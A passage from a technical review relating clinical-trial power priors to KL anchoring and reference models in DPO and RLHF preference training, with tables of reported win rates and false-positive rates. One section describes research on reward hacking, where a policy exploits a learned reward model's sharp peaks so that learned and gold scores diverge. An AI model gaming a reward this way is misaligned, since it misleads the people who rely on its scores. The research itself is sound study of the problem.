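which can never exceed 1/√a0. Perfect agreement therefore favours full borrowing over a0 = 0.5 by a factor of at most 1.41, however many patients the trials have. Evidence of conflict has no such limit. If the gap is real, m(1) shrinks exponentially as the trials grow.

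The usual prior for the exponent a0 is a beta distribution, Be(p, q), which covers values between 0 and 1. Pawel and colleagues prove that even when the datasets agree perfectly, the posterior can get no closer to one than Be(p + ½, q). With a flat prior, the average exponent therefore rises from 0.5 to at most 0.6. They suggest that this happens because the exponent represents variation between trials. Information about that variation depends on the number of datasets, which adding patients doesn't increase.

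The method can also respond weakly when the old and new data conflict. Suppose the new trial is so large that its estimate has no error, and the old estimate is three of its own standard errors away from it. With a flat prior, the posterior for a0 peaks at about 0.1, but its mean is still 0.31.

Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, extended the analysis to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. They hold the gap between the trials fixed and let both trials grow in proportion. The posterior for a0 then collapses to zero, however small the gap. If the two trials instead have the same size, the same covariates and matching outcomes, the posterior approaches a distribution proportional to

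(a0 / (a0 + 1))^(k/2) · p(a0),

where k is the number of regression coefficients. This doesn't collapse to one for any fixed k, but it does move closer as k grows. With a flat prior, the mean is 0.58 for one coefficient, 0.80 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. Each coefficient provides another comparison between the trials, and a single a0 has to account for all of them. Shen and colleagues see a possible risk of overfitting in this.

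### Which of the two limits is a fault

Reznik argues that the collapse to zero is correct, because his optimal exponent shrinks in the same way while the effective sample size levels off at its cap.

Pawel and colleagues' formula for a single parameter supports him, with a qualification. When both trials are large and their populations really differ, a flat prior on a0 leads to a posterior roughly proportional to √a0 · exp(−a0 · n0 · D), where D is the KL divergence per observation between the two populations. This posterior peaks at 1/(2 · n0 · D), which is Reznik's optimum for a large old trial, but its mean is three times as high. For true rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the optimum is to borrow about 6 patients, while the normalised power prior would borrow about 18 on average.

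Reznik treats the failure to reach one under agreement as a real loss, and he gives its price. If the populations are identical and the model has d parameters, using an exponent below one costs

(d/2) · [log(1/a0) − (1 − a0)] nats

of predictive log-loss. The price turns out to be low. Taking the means of 0.58, 0.80 and 0.96 as if they were fixed exponents, the cost is between 0.03 and 0.12 nats in all three cases. A trial that needed the old data to reach a firm conclusion may still miss the precision.

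An analyst can reduce the loss by choosing a prior for a0 that favours values near one. Shen and colleagues give a systematic way to choose it. The analyst states the largest tolerable gap between the trials, and what the posterior for a0 should look like at that gap and at no gap. An algorithm then finds the beta prior whose posteriors come closest to both targets. These priors often differ a lot from the flat one.

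### Choosing the exponent by marginal likelihood

Gravestock and Held (2017), in *Adaptive power priors with empirical Bayes for clinical trials*, avoid a prior on a0 altogether. They take the one exponent that maximises m(a0) and proceed as though they had fixed it in advance. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. In the normal case, the maximum is at

a0 = σ0² / (g² − σ²),

or at 1 if the gap g is smaller than √(σ² + σ0²). So the method borrows in full whenever the gap is within one standard deviation of what chance would produce. If the two populations are identical, that happens in about 68% of trials. With large trials and a real gap, the formula approaches Reznik's optimum. In the running example it comes close even with 40 new patients: the exact calculation with a flat initial prior gives a0 = 0.053, while Reznik's formula gives 0.057.

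Kopp-Schneider and colleagues applied the method to a trial of 40 children, borrowing from 40 adults of whom 12 had responded. The method borrowed the adult data in full whenever 9 to 16 of the children responded. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* reports a case with real data, in which analysts of a COVID-19 trial borrowed from 324 patients in the RECOVERY trial. The new trial alone gave a 28-day death rate of 24.1%, and full pooling gave 28.0%. Empirical Bayes set the exponent a0 to 0.52, equivalent to borrowing about 170 patients, and gave an estimate of 27.3%. That estimate is four fifths of the way from the new trial's rate to the fully pooled rate, even though the exponent was only about half.

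The weakness of empirical Bayes is that it picks a single exponent from a nearly flat curve, m(a0), and then ignores the uncertainty in that choice. Suppose 16 of the 40 new patients in the running example had responded instead of 20. The best exponent would be 0.40, but m(a0) is only 4% higher there than at full borrowing. With 15 responders the method would borrow in full, so one extra responder reduces the number of borrowed patients from 100 to 40.

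Kopp-Schneider and colleagues warn that under adaptive borrowing, more responders don't always strengthen the evidence that a drug works. Because of the jump, going from 15 to 16 responders in the example roughly doubles the posterior probability that the true rate is below 20%, as the estimate rises a little but loses much of its precision. The probability stays under 0.1% in both cases. The method can also miss a real conflict. If the true new rate were 0.50, about 8% of trials with 40 patients would have 15 or fewer responders by chance, and nearly all of those would borrow the old trial's data in full.

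### Commensurate priors

The power prior assumes that both trials measure the same θ and then weakens the old data. *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information* (2011) develops an alternative, the commensurate prior, which gives the old trial a parameter of its own, θ0, and links the two:

θ ~ Normal(θ0, 1/τ).

A large τ forces θ to stay close to θ0, so the analysis borrows heavily. A τ near zero leaves θ almost free. In the normal case, with a flat initial prior on θ0, any fixed τ corresponds to an exponent of

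a0 = σ0² / (σ0² + 1/τ).

As the old trial grows, σ0 shrinks and so does this exponent. The commensurate prior therefore has the cap on borrowing that Reznik derives for the power prior built in, and τ determines the level of that cap.

The new data have to help determine τ, and the prior on τ matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues describe a "spike and slab" prior, which puts some probability on τ ≈ 200 (the spike) and spreads the rest over small values (the slab). If θ is the log-odds of response, τ = 200 means that the two trials' log-odds typically differ by 0.07, and the 100 old patients in the running example would count as about 90. At τ = 3 the typical difference is 0.58, and the same patients would count as about 12. The same τ means something different on another scale, so Chen and colleagues advise checking the default settings for each problem.

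In a regression, each coefficient can have its own τ, so the analysis can borrow the old trial's findings about age and ignore its findings about the treatment. A single exponent for the whole dataset doesn't allow this.

### The robust mixture prior

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, start from several old trials. A hierarchical model estimates how much results vary from trial to trial and uses this to predict the next trial's parameter. The robust version mixes that informative prior with a vague one:

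w · p_old(θ) + (1 − w) · p_vague(θ).

After the new data arrive, the weight on the informative part becomes

w · Z_old / [w · Z_old + (1 − w) · Z_vague],

where Z_old and Z_vague are the probabilities that the two components gave to the new data. If the old trials predicted badly, Z_old is tiny and the vague component takes over.

The table compares three adaptive methods on the running example for different numbers of responders among the 40 new patients. All use flat initial priors. The informative part of the mixture here is a single old trial, counted in full, and w starts at 0.5.

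| New responders | a0 by empirical Bayes | Mean a0, normalised power prior | Mixture weight on the old trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 28 | below 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0004 |

With 20 responders, the estimated response rate is 0.48 under empirical Bayes, 0.46 under the mixture and 0.42 under the normalised power prior. With 12 or 16 responders, the three methods give nearly identical estimates, even though their exponents and weights look very different.

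The mixture detects agreement better than the normalised power prior because it compares only full borrowing with no borrowing, which make very different forecasts. The power prior also has to distinguish between values such as a0 = 1 and a0 = 0.5, which make similar forecasts. Agreement is also easier to detect with more patients. If both trials were ten times larger and still agreed exactly at 30%, the mixture's weight on the old trial would rise from 0.83 to 0.94.

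The width of the vague component needs care when the quantity being estimated has no natural limits, unlike a response rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. Doubling the width roughly halves Z_vague and so doubles the odds in favour of the old data. An analyst who makes the component extremely vague to be cautious will therefore keep relying on the old data unless the new data conflict with them enormously.

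### Seven priors on one melanoma trial

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues applied several of these methods to the same patients. The new trial, E1690, compared high-dose interferon with observation in 426 people with high-risk melanoma. The old trial, E1684, tested the same treatment in 262 patients and found a larger benefit. The outcome was the difference between the two arms in the share of patients alive without relapse after two years.

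The comparison also included two newer methods. The latent exchangeability prior treats each earlier patient as a member of either the new trial's population or a different one, and estimates the proportions. The propensity-score method divides patients into four groups by how closely their age, sex and lymph-node involvement resemble those of the new trial's patients. Each group gets its own fixed exponent, which depends on these characteristics and not on the patients' outcomes.

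The results below are for a survival model with a separate relapse rate in each period of follow-up. The last column applies Chen and colleagues' definition of effective sample size to their rounded standard deviations, so its figures are rough.

| Prior | Benefit (percentage points) | Standard deviation | Probability of benefit | Old patients borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague (no borrowing) | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.868 | 0 |
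| Hierarchical model | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.879 | about 0 |
| Commensurate | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.876 | about 0 |
| Latent exchangeability | 6.8 | 4.2 | 0.942 | 110 |
| Power prior, a0 = 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.965 | 130 |
| Normalised power prior | 8.0 | 3.9 | 0.979 | 190 |
| Propensity-score groups | 8.4 | 3.7 | 0.989 | 260 |

The 95% interval excludes zero for the last two priors and includes it for the other five. But when Chen and colleagues used a survival model that allowed for a fraction of cured patients, every prior's interval included zero. The interval under the normalised power prior, for example, ran from −0.3 to 14.9 points.

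The commensurate prior and the hierarchical model borrowed almost nothing, but this wasn't a fair test of either, because Chen and colleagues let them share only the effects of age, sex and lymph nodes between the trials. The underlying relapse rates, which largely determine the outcome, had separate priors. The propensity-score figure is also hard to compare with the rest, because that method used a simpler survival model within each group.

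The normalised power prior started with a flat prior on a0 and still borrowed more than a fixed exponent of 0.5. Shen and colleagues' result may explain this, because the model for each arm had about eight parameters, which allowed more comparisons between the trials than a single response rate would. It's unclear whether the extra borrowing was wise, since the old trial's larger benefit helped raise the estimate. One pair of trials can't settle that question, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often each prior would produce a false positive.

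They also compared the priors on the two AZT trials that Ibrahim and Chen had analysed, this time including the robust mixture. The commensurate prior did borrow in this comparison. All five adaptive priors gave narrower intervals than the new data alone. The robust mixture gave wider intervals than the normalised power prior, and much wider ones than the latent exchangeability prior.

### Lessons for an adaptive anchor

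Nobody has tested these results on language models, so applying them to an adaptive β is an inference. The trial methods estimate how far two sources of data differ, and they treat any difference as a reason to discount the old source. With preference data, a rule that loosened the anchor whenever the labels disagreed with the reference would do so even when the labels were bad, so a developer should relabel a sample before loosening the anchor.

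The number of comparisons between the data and the reference also matters more than the number of labels. If one number has to describe how far a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs departs from the reference, there is only one comparison, as when a statistician has two large trials. Splitting the pairs by topic gives more comparisons, much as several old trials do for the hierarchical model. It would show how much agreement varies between topics, and a topic with few labels could borrow information from the others.

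A developer should test an adaptive rule on data that agree with the reference model as well as on data that conflict with it. One way is to simulate preference labels from the reference model's own probabilities, which makes the reference correct by construction, and see whether the rule moves towards its strongest anchor. The rule should then loosen the anchor when some of the simulated labels are reversed. If a rule passes only the second check, it behaves like the normalised power prior for a single response rate, because the strength of its anchor depends mostly on the developer's starting value when the data agree with the reference.

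## Adjusting the anchor during preference training

A fixed β anchors every preference pair equally throughout training. Several methods change β during training or replace the reference, and most have outperformed a fixed anchor in their developers' own tests. Adaptive trial methods lower a0 when old and new data disagree. The language model methods mostly respond to other signals, such as how far the model has moved or how well it has learned a pair, so they can adapt without detecting any conflict with the reference.

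### Holding the distance constant

Automatic adjustment of β is as old as RLHF on language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose a target KL divergence and let a controller move β towards whatever value would produce it. Lambert gives the rule as

e = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2,

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

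Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. The limit keeps one noisy measurement from changing β much, but the steps compound, so β doubles in about 35 steps if the KL stays well above the target.

Runs with different random seeds end at about the same KL under this rule, which makes them easier to compare. The controller also corrects for reward scale. If a developer doubles every reward, β settles at twice its previous value and the resulting model is the same.

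The developer still has to choose a number, now a target distance in nats, and the controller adjusts β to reach it regardless of how good the reference is. In the example about the sky, the reference gave the better answer a probability of 0.2, and β = 1 moved the model 0.11 nats. If the reference had given that answer a probability of 0.8, a controller with a target of 0.11 nats would have settled at a β of about 0.56. The controller therefore anchors the model almost twice as firmly when the reference disagrees with the reward. An adaptive power prior anchors it less firmly when they disagree.

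Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite, and that the open-instruct code now uses a constant 0.05. The recipes for two recent large models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty.

### Changing β with each batch

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that the best β depends on the preference pairs. They used Anthropic's HH dataset, about 170,000 dialogues in which the two answers are often close in quality, and a second version in which they widened the gap by replacing each rejected answer with one from a small fine-tuned model. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 42% to 33%, but raising β helped on the pairs with wider gaps.

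Their method estimates the gap from the model in training. As before, m_θ and m_ref are the log-probability margins of the preferred answer over the rejected one, under the trained model and the reference. For each pair, the method computes

M = β0 · (m_θ − m_ref),

where β0 is a starting value, typically 0.1. The β for a batch is then

β0 · [1 + α · (average M in the batch − M0)].

M0 is a running average of M over earlier batches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly β responds. With α = 0.5 and M0 = 0.6, a batch that averages 1.0 gets a β of 0.12, and one that averages 0.2 gets 0.08.

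A filter also keeps 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose M is near the running average. Wu and colleagues think the model has little left to learn from a pair with a very high M, and that a pair with a very low M may be mislabelled. The table shows percentage win rates on HH for two sizes of Pythia model.

| Method | 410 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2 | 51.5 |
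| Changing β only | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| Filter only | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.2 | 57.1 |

For the smaller model, most of the improvement came from the filter. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate from 40.4% to 43.4%. Mistral-7B's rose from 21.0% to 23.6%, but its raw win rate fell from 21.6% to 20.4%.

Because M0 follows the average of M, the batch β stays close to β0 over the whole run. Even if every label in the dataset contradicted the reference, β would still stay around 0.1. The rule varies anchor strength between batches, but the developer still has to choose the overall level.

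Wu and colleagues first tried using a separate β for each pair. On a mixture of 60% original and 40% wide-gap pairs, this gave a win rate of 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for DPO and 34.9% for the version with one β per batch. They attribute the drop to outliers, because a pair with an extreme M gets an extreme β, which makes its M even more extreme.

### Changing β for each pair

In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) got per-pair adjustment to work with a different test. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the model's margin on a pair would change if β were slightly smaller or larger. It needs no extra training runs because it combines the logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) of the current model and the reference. It multiplies the difference between the two models' logits by 1 + ε to imitate a smaller β,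 and by 1 − ε to imitate a larger one.

In ε-DPO, a pair gets β/(1 + ε) if its margin grows steadily as the anchor weakens, β/(1 − ε) if it grows steadily as the anchor strengthens, and the unchanged β otherwise. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next batch. Suppose β is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, and β goes down for 60% of the pairs in a batch, up for 30%, and stays the same for 10%. The next batch then starts at 0.0997. If the same proportions persisted, β would halve in about 240 steps, so ε-DPO can change the overall level of β, which β-DPO cannot.

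Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback reached a corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 35.6% with ε-DPO, compared with 26.8% with DPO. The gain on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, was much smaller, from 16.3% to 17.2%.

ε-DPO and β-DPO tend to make opposite decisions. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs for which their test favours a higher β have smaller implicit reward margins, on average, than the pairs for which it favours a lower one. β-DPO raises β when those margins are large. Both methods beat DPO in their developers' tests, which is hard to explain if each is finding the right amount of trust in the reference.

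Part of the answer is that β also scales the training signal, as Kruzhilov pointed out. Δ is again the model's gain on the reference, m_θ − m_ref. The slope β · σ(−β · Δ) increases with β while β · Δ is below about 1.28 and decreases above that, so a higher β strengthens the signal from a pair the model has barely learned. Lee and colleagues describe their method as strengthening the signal from confusing pairs. Wu and colleagues describe a low β as allowing bolder updates. A low β would eventually let the model move further from the reference, but it doesn't necessarily make the first training steps larger.

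The ε-DPO test can also be simplified. For whole answers, the estimated margin under a slightly weaker anchor is

m_θ + ε · (m_θ − m_ref),

so the margin grows exactly when m_θ is larger than m_ref. (The actual method works token by token, which adds a correction for how far the model has moved along each answer.) This simplification follows from the formulas and is not how Lee and colleagues present the test.

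This means neither method reliably detects when the reference was wrong. Suppose training has raised the model's margin from −3 to −1 on one pair and from 3 to 5 on another. The reference contradicts the label only on the first pair, but the gain is 2 nats on both. β-DPO therefore computes the same M for each, and ε-DPO treats them alike apart from the token-level correction. HyPO treats them differently because it clips only the first pair's reference margin.

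### Treating β as random

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, interpret β as a measure of how decisively people choose the better answer, and they let it vary from one comparison to the next. The idea comes from the mixed logit models that economists use to study choices such as how to travel to work. The loss for a pair becomes

−log E[σ(β · Δ)],

where the average E runs over a log-normal or gamma distribution of β. Training learns the parameters of this distribution along with the model's weights. A pair that the model ranks badly wrong costs less than it would with a single β of the same average size, because some of the possible values of β are small. Contradictory labels therefore pull less hard on the model.

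The largest gains came on PRISM, a dataset from more than 1,500 annotators designed to capture differences in values. Pythia-2.8B beat its supervised fine-tuned version 51.1% of the time after DPO, 59.6% with the log-normal distribution and 62.3% with the gamma. On HH, which had about 115 annotators, the log-normal version scored 2.4 points higher than DPO and the gamma version scored 11 points lower.

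These figures are uncertain. A fuller set of results in the paper's appendix puts DPO at 58.7% and the gamma version at 64.0% in the same PRISM setting, a gain of 5.3 points rather than 11.2. With 425 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Also in the appendix, a log-normal distribution with fixed parameters scored 63.5%, while a learned one scored 61.0% at the learning rate used for the main results. On this model, however, learning the gamma distribution raised its score from 49.7% to 64.0%. It's therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning the distribution and how much from using one at all.

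MixDPO's random β and the normalised power prior's random a0 describe uncertainty about different things. A trial has a single a0, which sets how far to trust all of the old data. MixDPO draws a new β for every preference pair, so the spread of β describes variation within the new data, and about 55,000 pairs contain a lot of information about that variation. The learned spread narrowed quickly on HH and stayed wider on PRISM. Imai and colleagues take the spread as a sign of how varied the preferences are, but it doesn't measure whether the reference agrees with them.

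### Why the DPO loss cannot choose β

If training can learn a distribution for β, it might seem simpler to make β one more trainable number and let the DPO loss set it. This fails. A pair with gain Δ contributes −log σ(β · Δ) to the loss, and the slope of that term with respect to β is

−Δ · σ(−β · Δ).

The slope is negative whenever the gain Δ is positive, so if every pair has a positive gain, raising β always lowers the loss and no finite β is best. The table gives the average loss for three pairs with gains of 10, 20 and 40 nats, and for the same three plus a pair with a gain of −10 nats.

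| β | All gains positive | With one negative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.443 |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 2.50 |

Every row describes the same model at the same distance from the reference. In the middle column, the loss falls almost to zero even though the model's answers don't change.

The negative gain in the last column gives β a best value of about 0.09, but this value only measures how well the gains predict the labels. Lee and colleagues make a related point when they call β the inverse temperature of a classifier. The best value also disappears once training corrects the fourth pair, which a large network can usually do by memorising the label, and β then rises without limit.

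MixDPO has the same weakness in principle, because once all the gains are positive, moving the whole distribution of β upwards lowers its loss too. Imai and colleagues make only one pass over the data, so many pairs probably still have negative gains when the model trains on them. Their settings also limit how far β can move. One pass is about 860 updates, and at a learning rate of 10^−4, an optimiser that takes steps of roughly constant size could change the log of β by only about 0.1. Anyone who trains for longer should plot the average β and check that it levels off.

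In trials, a random a0 fails in a similar way when the normalising constant C(a0) is left out. The DPO loss has no such constant to restore, because the probabilities of the two possible labels, σ(β · Δ) and σ(−β · Δ), already add up to one. It instead lacks a penalty for combining a large β with a model far from the reference.

In the explicit KL-penalised objective, E[r] − β · KL, the penalty can only lower the total, so a developer who maximised over β as well as the policy would get β = 0. The two formulas for the same training problem therefore give opposite extremes for β, and neither result is evidence about the reference.

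A Bayesian fix would treat exp(−β · KL) as a prior over models and divide it by a constant that depends on β. Computing that constant isn't feasible because it requires integrating over every possible setting of the network's weights. Even in trials, where the fix is practical, the corresponding exponent for a single response rate barely changes when the data agree. The information needed to choose β has to come from outside the loss, such as from a target KL or scores on separate tests.

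### Moving the reference

Another group of methods leaves β unchanged and updates the reference during training. TR-DPO, introduced by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues in 2024, either replaces the reference with a copy of the current model at fixed intervals or gradually blends the current model's weights into it.

The effect on the ideal optimum is easy to derive. With the original reference, the optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Using that model as the reference for a second stage multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, which gives π_ref · exp(2r/β). After k stages, with a reset between each stage and the next, the optimum is

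π ∝ π_ref · exp(k · r/β),

which is also the optimum of a single run with an anchor strength of β/k.

In the example about the sky, with β = 1 and a reward difference of 1, the good answer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 after one stage, 0.65 after two and 0.97 after five. With enough stages, the model would give only the highest-scoring answer, even with β fixed. The original reference keeps an exponent of 1 throughout, so neither resetting nor lowering β discounts it the way lowering a0 discounts an old trial.

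Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores are win rates in percent.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
| TR-DPO, periodic copying | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, gradual blending | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

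Lee and colleagues took the β-DPO and TR-DPO scores from those methods' own papers, so training details may differ. TR-DPO's gains are much larger before correcting for length, which suggests that it made answers longer. In a separate test on HH with a 2-billion-parameter model, they found that TR-DPO moved further from the original reference than DPO or ε-DPO and could not match ε-DPO at the same KL. The derivation predicts the extra distance, since every reset effectively lowers β.

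### Why resets can beat a smaller β

If k stages at β have the same optimum as one run at β/k, resets should have no advantage over a smaller β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. In place of human judgement, a large "gold" reward model labelled the preference pairs used to train a smaller reward model, and later evaluated the results. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often, in percent, the gold model preferred each trained model's summary to the one in the dataset.

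| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Ackermann and colleagues tuned β for the fixed-reference runs, so a poorly chosen β doesn't explain the gap. They also compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run without resets at β = 0.06. The two should have the same optimum after five stages. At about that point, they had similar scores from the learned reward model, as expected from the derivation, but the gold score was much higher with resets.

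Two models can get the same learned reward with answers of different quality, and the derivation covers only the learned reward at the ideal optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Within each stage, the reward rises quickly and levels off. If training continues past that point, the gradients shrink and the model settles where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. In these flatter regions, the learned reward model's scores for the current answers also matched the gold model's more closely. The next stage starts from there, with a penalty that keeps the model near this region, where the reward is fairly reliable.

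One control supports this account. It kept the original reference but lowered β to β/2, β/3 and so on at the points where resets would have happened, so each stage had the same ideal optimum as it would with resets. This schedule beat a constant β but did not match resets. The theory behind the explanation is weaker because it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, while text is discrete. It also does not rule out a region that is flat but wrong.

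Resets made little difference to DPO in these experiments, changing its scores by between −1.4 and +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit. Resets also did less well with GRPO on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for which GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the answers. Resets scored slightly higher than a tuned fixed reference with a 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% against 16.9%), but lower at 1.5 billion (27.1% against 27.6%) and 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%). When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline at 1.5 billion parameters with two other seeds, resets beat the fixed reference only in the run with the strongest reward model.

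### Training again with a better reference

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) first train a model on the preference data with DPO or SimPO. They then run DPO on the same data, starting again from the original checkpoint and using the trained model as the reference.

Using a trained reference changes how much each pair counts at the start of training. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a gradient weight of one half. With a trained reference, β = 0.05, and a model margin of zero, a pair starts with a weight of 0.88 if its reference margin is 40 nats and 0.12 if it is −40 nats.

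When the reference disagrees with a label, Pre-DPO therefore favours the reference by giving the pair less weight, whereas HyPO favours the label. Favouring the reference is easier to defend in Pre-DPO because its reference has already been trained on the labels, so a pair it still ranks wrongly may be mislabelled or too hard to learn. However, Pre-DPO would also give less weight to a genuine but unusual preference.

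Across four Llama and Qwen models, Pre-DPO raised the corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate by an average of 2.5 points. Extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one pass of DPO scored 36.3%, two passes scored 35.2%, and Pre-DPO, which takes as much computing time as two passes, scored 39.3%.

The tuned values of β suggest that the weighting matters more than the final target. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the best β was 0.005 in ordinary DPO and 0.2 in the second run of Pre-DPO. By the reasoning used for resets, the two runs combined have the same ideal target as a single run with β = 1/(1/0.005 + 1/0.2), or about 0.0049. That target is almost the same as ordinary DPO's, yet the corrected win rate rose from 24.8% to 27.4%. Arena-Hard fell slightly, from 33.1% to 32.6%, so the improvement isn't consistent on this model.

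### When a constant strength is enough

For trials, Reznik proves that no schedule for a0 beats the best constant exponent when the difference between the old and new populations stays the same. Ordinary DPO has a frozen reference and a fixed set of labels, so the disagreement between them doesn't change either. The theorem concerns a0 and predictive log-loss, and nobody has proved a version for β. Still, it gives us a reason to ask where an adaptive method's gains come from when that disagreement is constant.

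MixDPO's reported gains may be due to a weak baseline. Imai and colleagues compared it only with DPO at β = 0.1, although β had worked best between 0.01 and 0.02 in the DPO sweeps described earlier. Pan and colleagues tuned their baselines, as did Ackermann and colleagues, so a weak baseline is less likely to explain their gains.

The theorem also doesn't rule out real gains from adjusting the anchor. It compares one old population with one new one, so different topics or pairs could still need different strengths. It assumes exact Bayesian updating, but the result of training a language model depends on the path training takes. And in reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a learned reward changes as the model changes, so the problem shifts even if the preference data stay fixed. That may be why a falling β beat a constant one in the Reddit experiment.

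A moving reference has a clearer purpose when preferences change during training. In *ATLAS*, Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) train a small model to write programs for tasks including routing and packing, and use a program to score each attempt. Their method, EvoDPO, replaces the reference only if the candidate scores better by a set amount on a sample of prompts and its average KL per token from the current reference stays within a limit. The score requirement gives EvoDPO a check outside the preference loss that TR-DPO lacks.

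Their mathematical analysis covers an idealised version of this method, without the acceptance rule, for preferences that drift over time. The learner uses a sliding window of recent comparisons. A longer window reduces noise but includes more outdated preferences, so the bound on total error has a term that grows with both the window and the amount of drift. Without drift, that term vanishes and the longest window gives the best bound, consistent with Reznik's theorem.

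Two extra runs would test whether adapting β is useful. The first fixes β at the average value from the adaptive run. If it scores as well, any gain came from that average rather than from varying β. For methods that set β for each pair, the second run keeps the same values in each batch but shuffles them among the pairs. If the score doesn't drop, matching β to individual pairs wasn't helping. These controls are a proposal, and each needs several seeds because many of the gains above are only two or three points.

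## What goes wrong when the anchor is too strong

Borrowing too heavily from an old control group can make a useless drug look effective. In the running example, 30 of 100 old controls and 20 of 40 new ones responded. Suppose the new trial also has 40 treated patients and the drug does nothing, so the true response rate is 0.50 in both arms. The old controls pull the estimated control rate below 0.50, and the difference between the treated and control rates looks like a benefit of the drug.

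*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how often this leads to a false positive. The table applies it to the example, using a test with a false-positive rate of 2.5% when nothing is borrowed. The figures are approximate because the calculation treats outcomes as normally distributed with the same spread in every group.

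| a0 | Average estimated benefit | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 4 points | 5% |
| 0.5 | 11 points | 19% |
| 1 | 14 points | 34% |

Even Reznik's exponent of 0.057, which is close to the best value for prediction, would raise the rate to about 3.7%.

For outcomes with no upper limit, the false-positive rate under any fixed amount of borrowing approaches 100% as the new controls' true average moves further above the old one. Calderazzo and colleagues report that choosing a0 by marginal likelihood keeps the rate bounded and returns it to normal when the conflict is large. Under a common version of the robust mixture prior, whose vague part carries as much information as one patient, the rate rises again when the conflict is extreme.

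### Errors in a simulated cancer trial

If the new controls do worse than the old ones, borrowing hides a real benefit instead. Brard, Hampson and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, measured both errors for a planned trial of the drug mifamurtide in osteosarcoma, a rare bone cancer. They simulated 5,000 trials per scenario, each with 105 new patients split equally between two arms, and borrowed from 165 historical controls at fixed exponents of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. They declared the drug better if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 90%. Without borrowing, this loose rule gave false positives about 10% of the time.

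When the new controls did better than the old ones, full borrowing raised the false-positive rate from 10.2% to 19.4%. When the new controls did worse, full borrowing cut the false-positive rate from 10.4% to 1.4%, but the trial's power to detect a 21% reduction in events such as relapse or death fell from 38.2% to 16.8%. When the two groups did equally well, full borrowing raised power from 35.9% to 44.8%.

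These conflicts weren't extreme, because Brard and colleagues set the new controls' survival at the limits of the 95% confidence intervals they had estimated from a real earlier trial. They also found that an exponent of 0.3 captured most of the available gain in power.

Adaptive borrowing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* (Jesse, Uschner and colleagues, 2026) compared three adaptive methods on simulated trials with 60 treated patients and 30 controls. One method used a commensurate prior and also weighted old patients by their similarity to the new ones. Its false-positive rate rose from 2.9% to 6.2%, against a target of 2.5%, when the old and new controls had an unrecorded difference of a third of a standard deviation. A method that averages over models with and without borrowing reached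 only 3.7%, but it also gained less power when the groups matched (5.3% against 9.3%).

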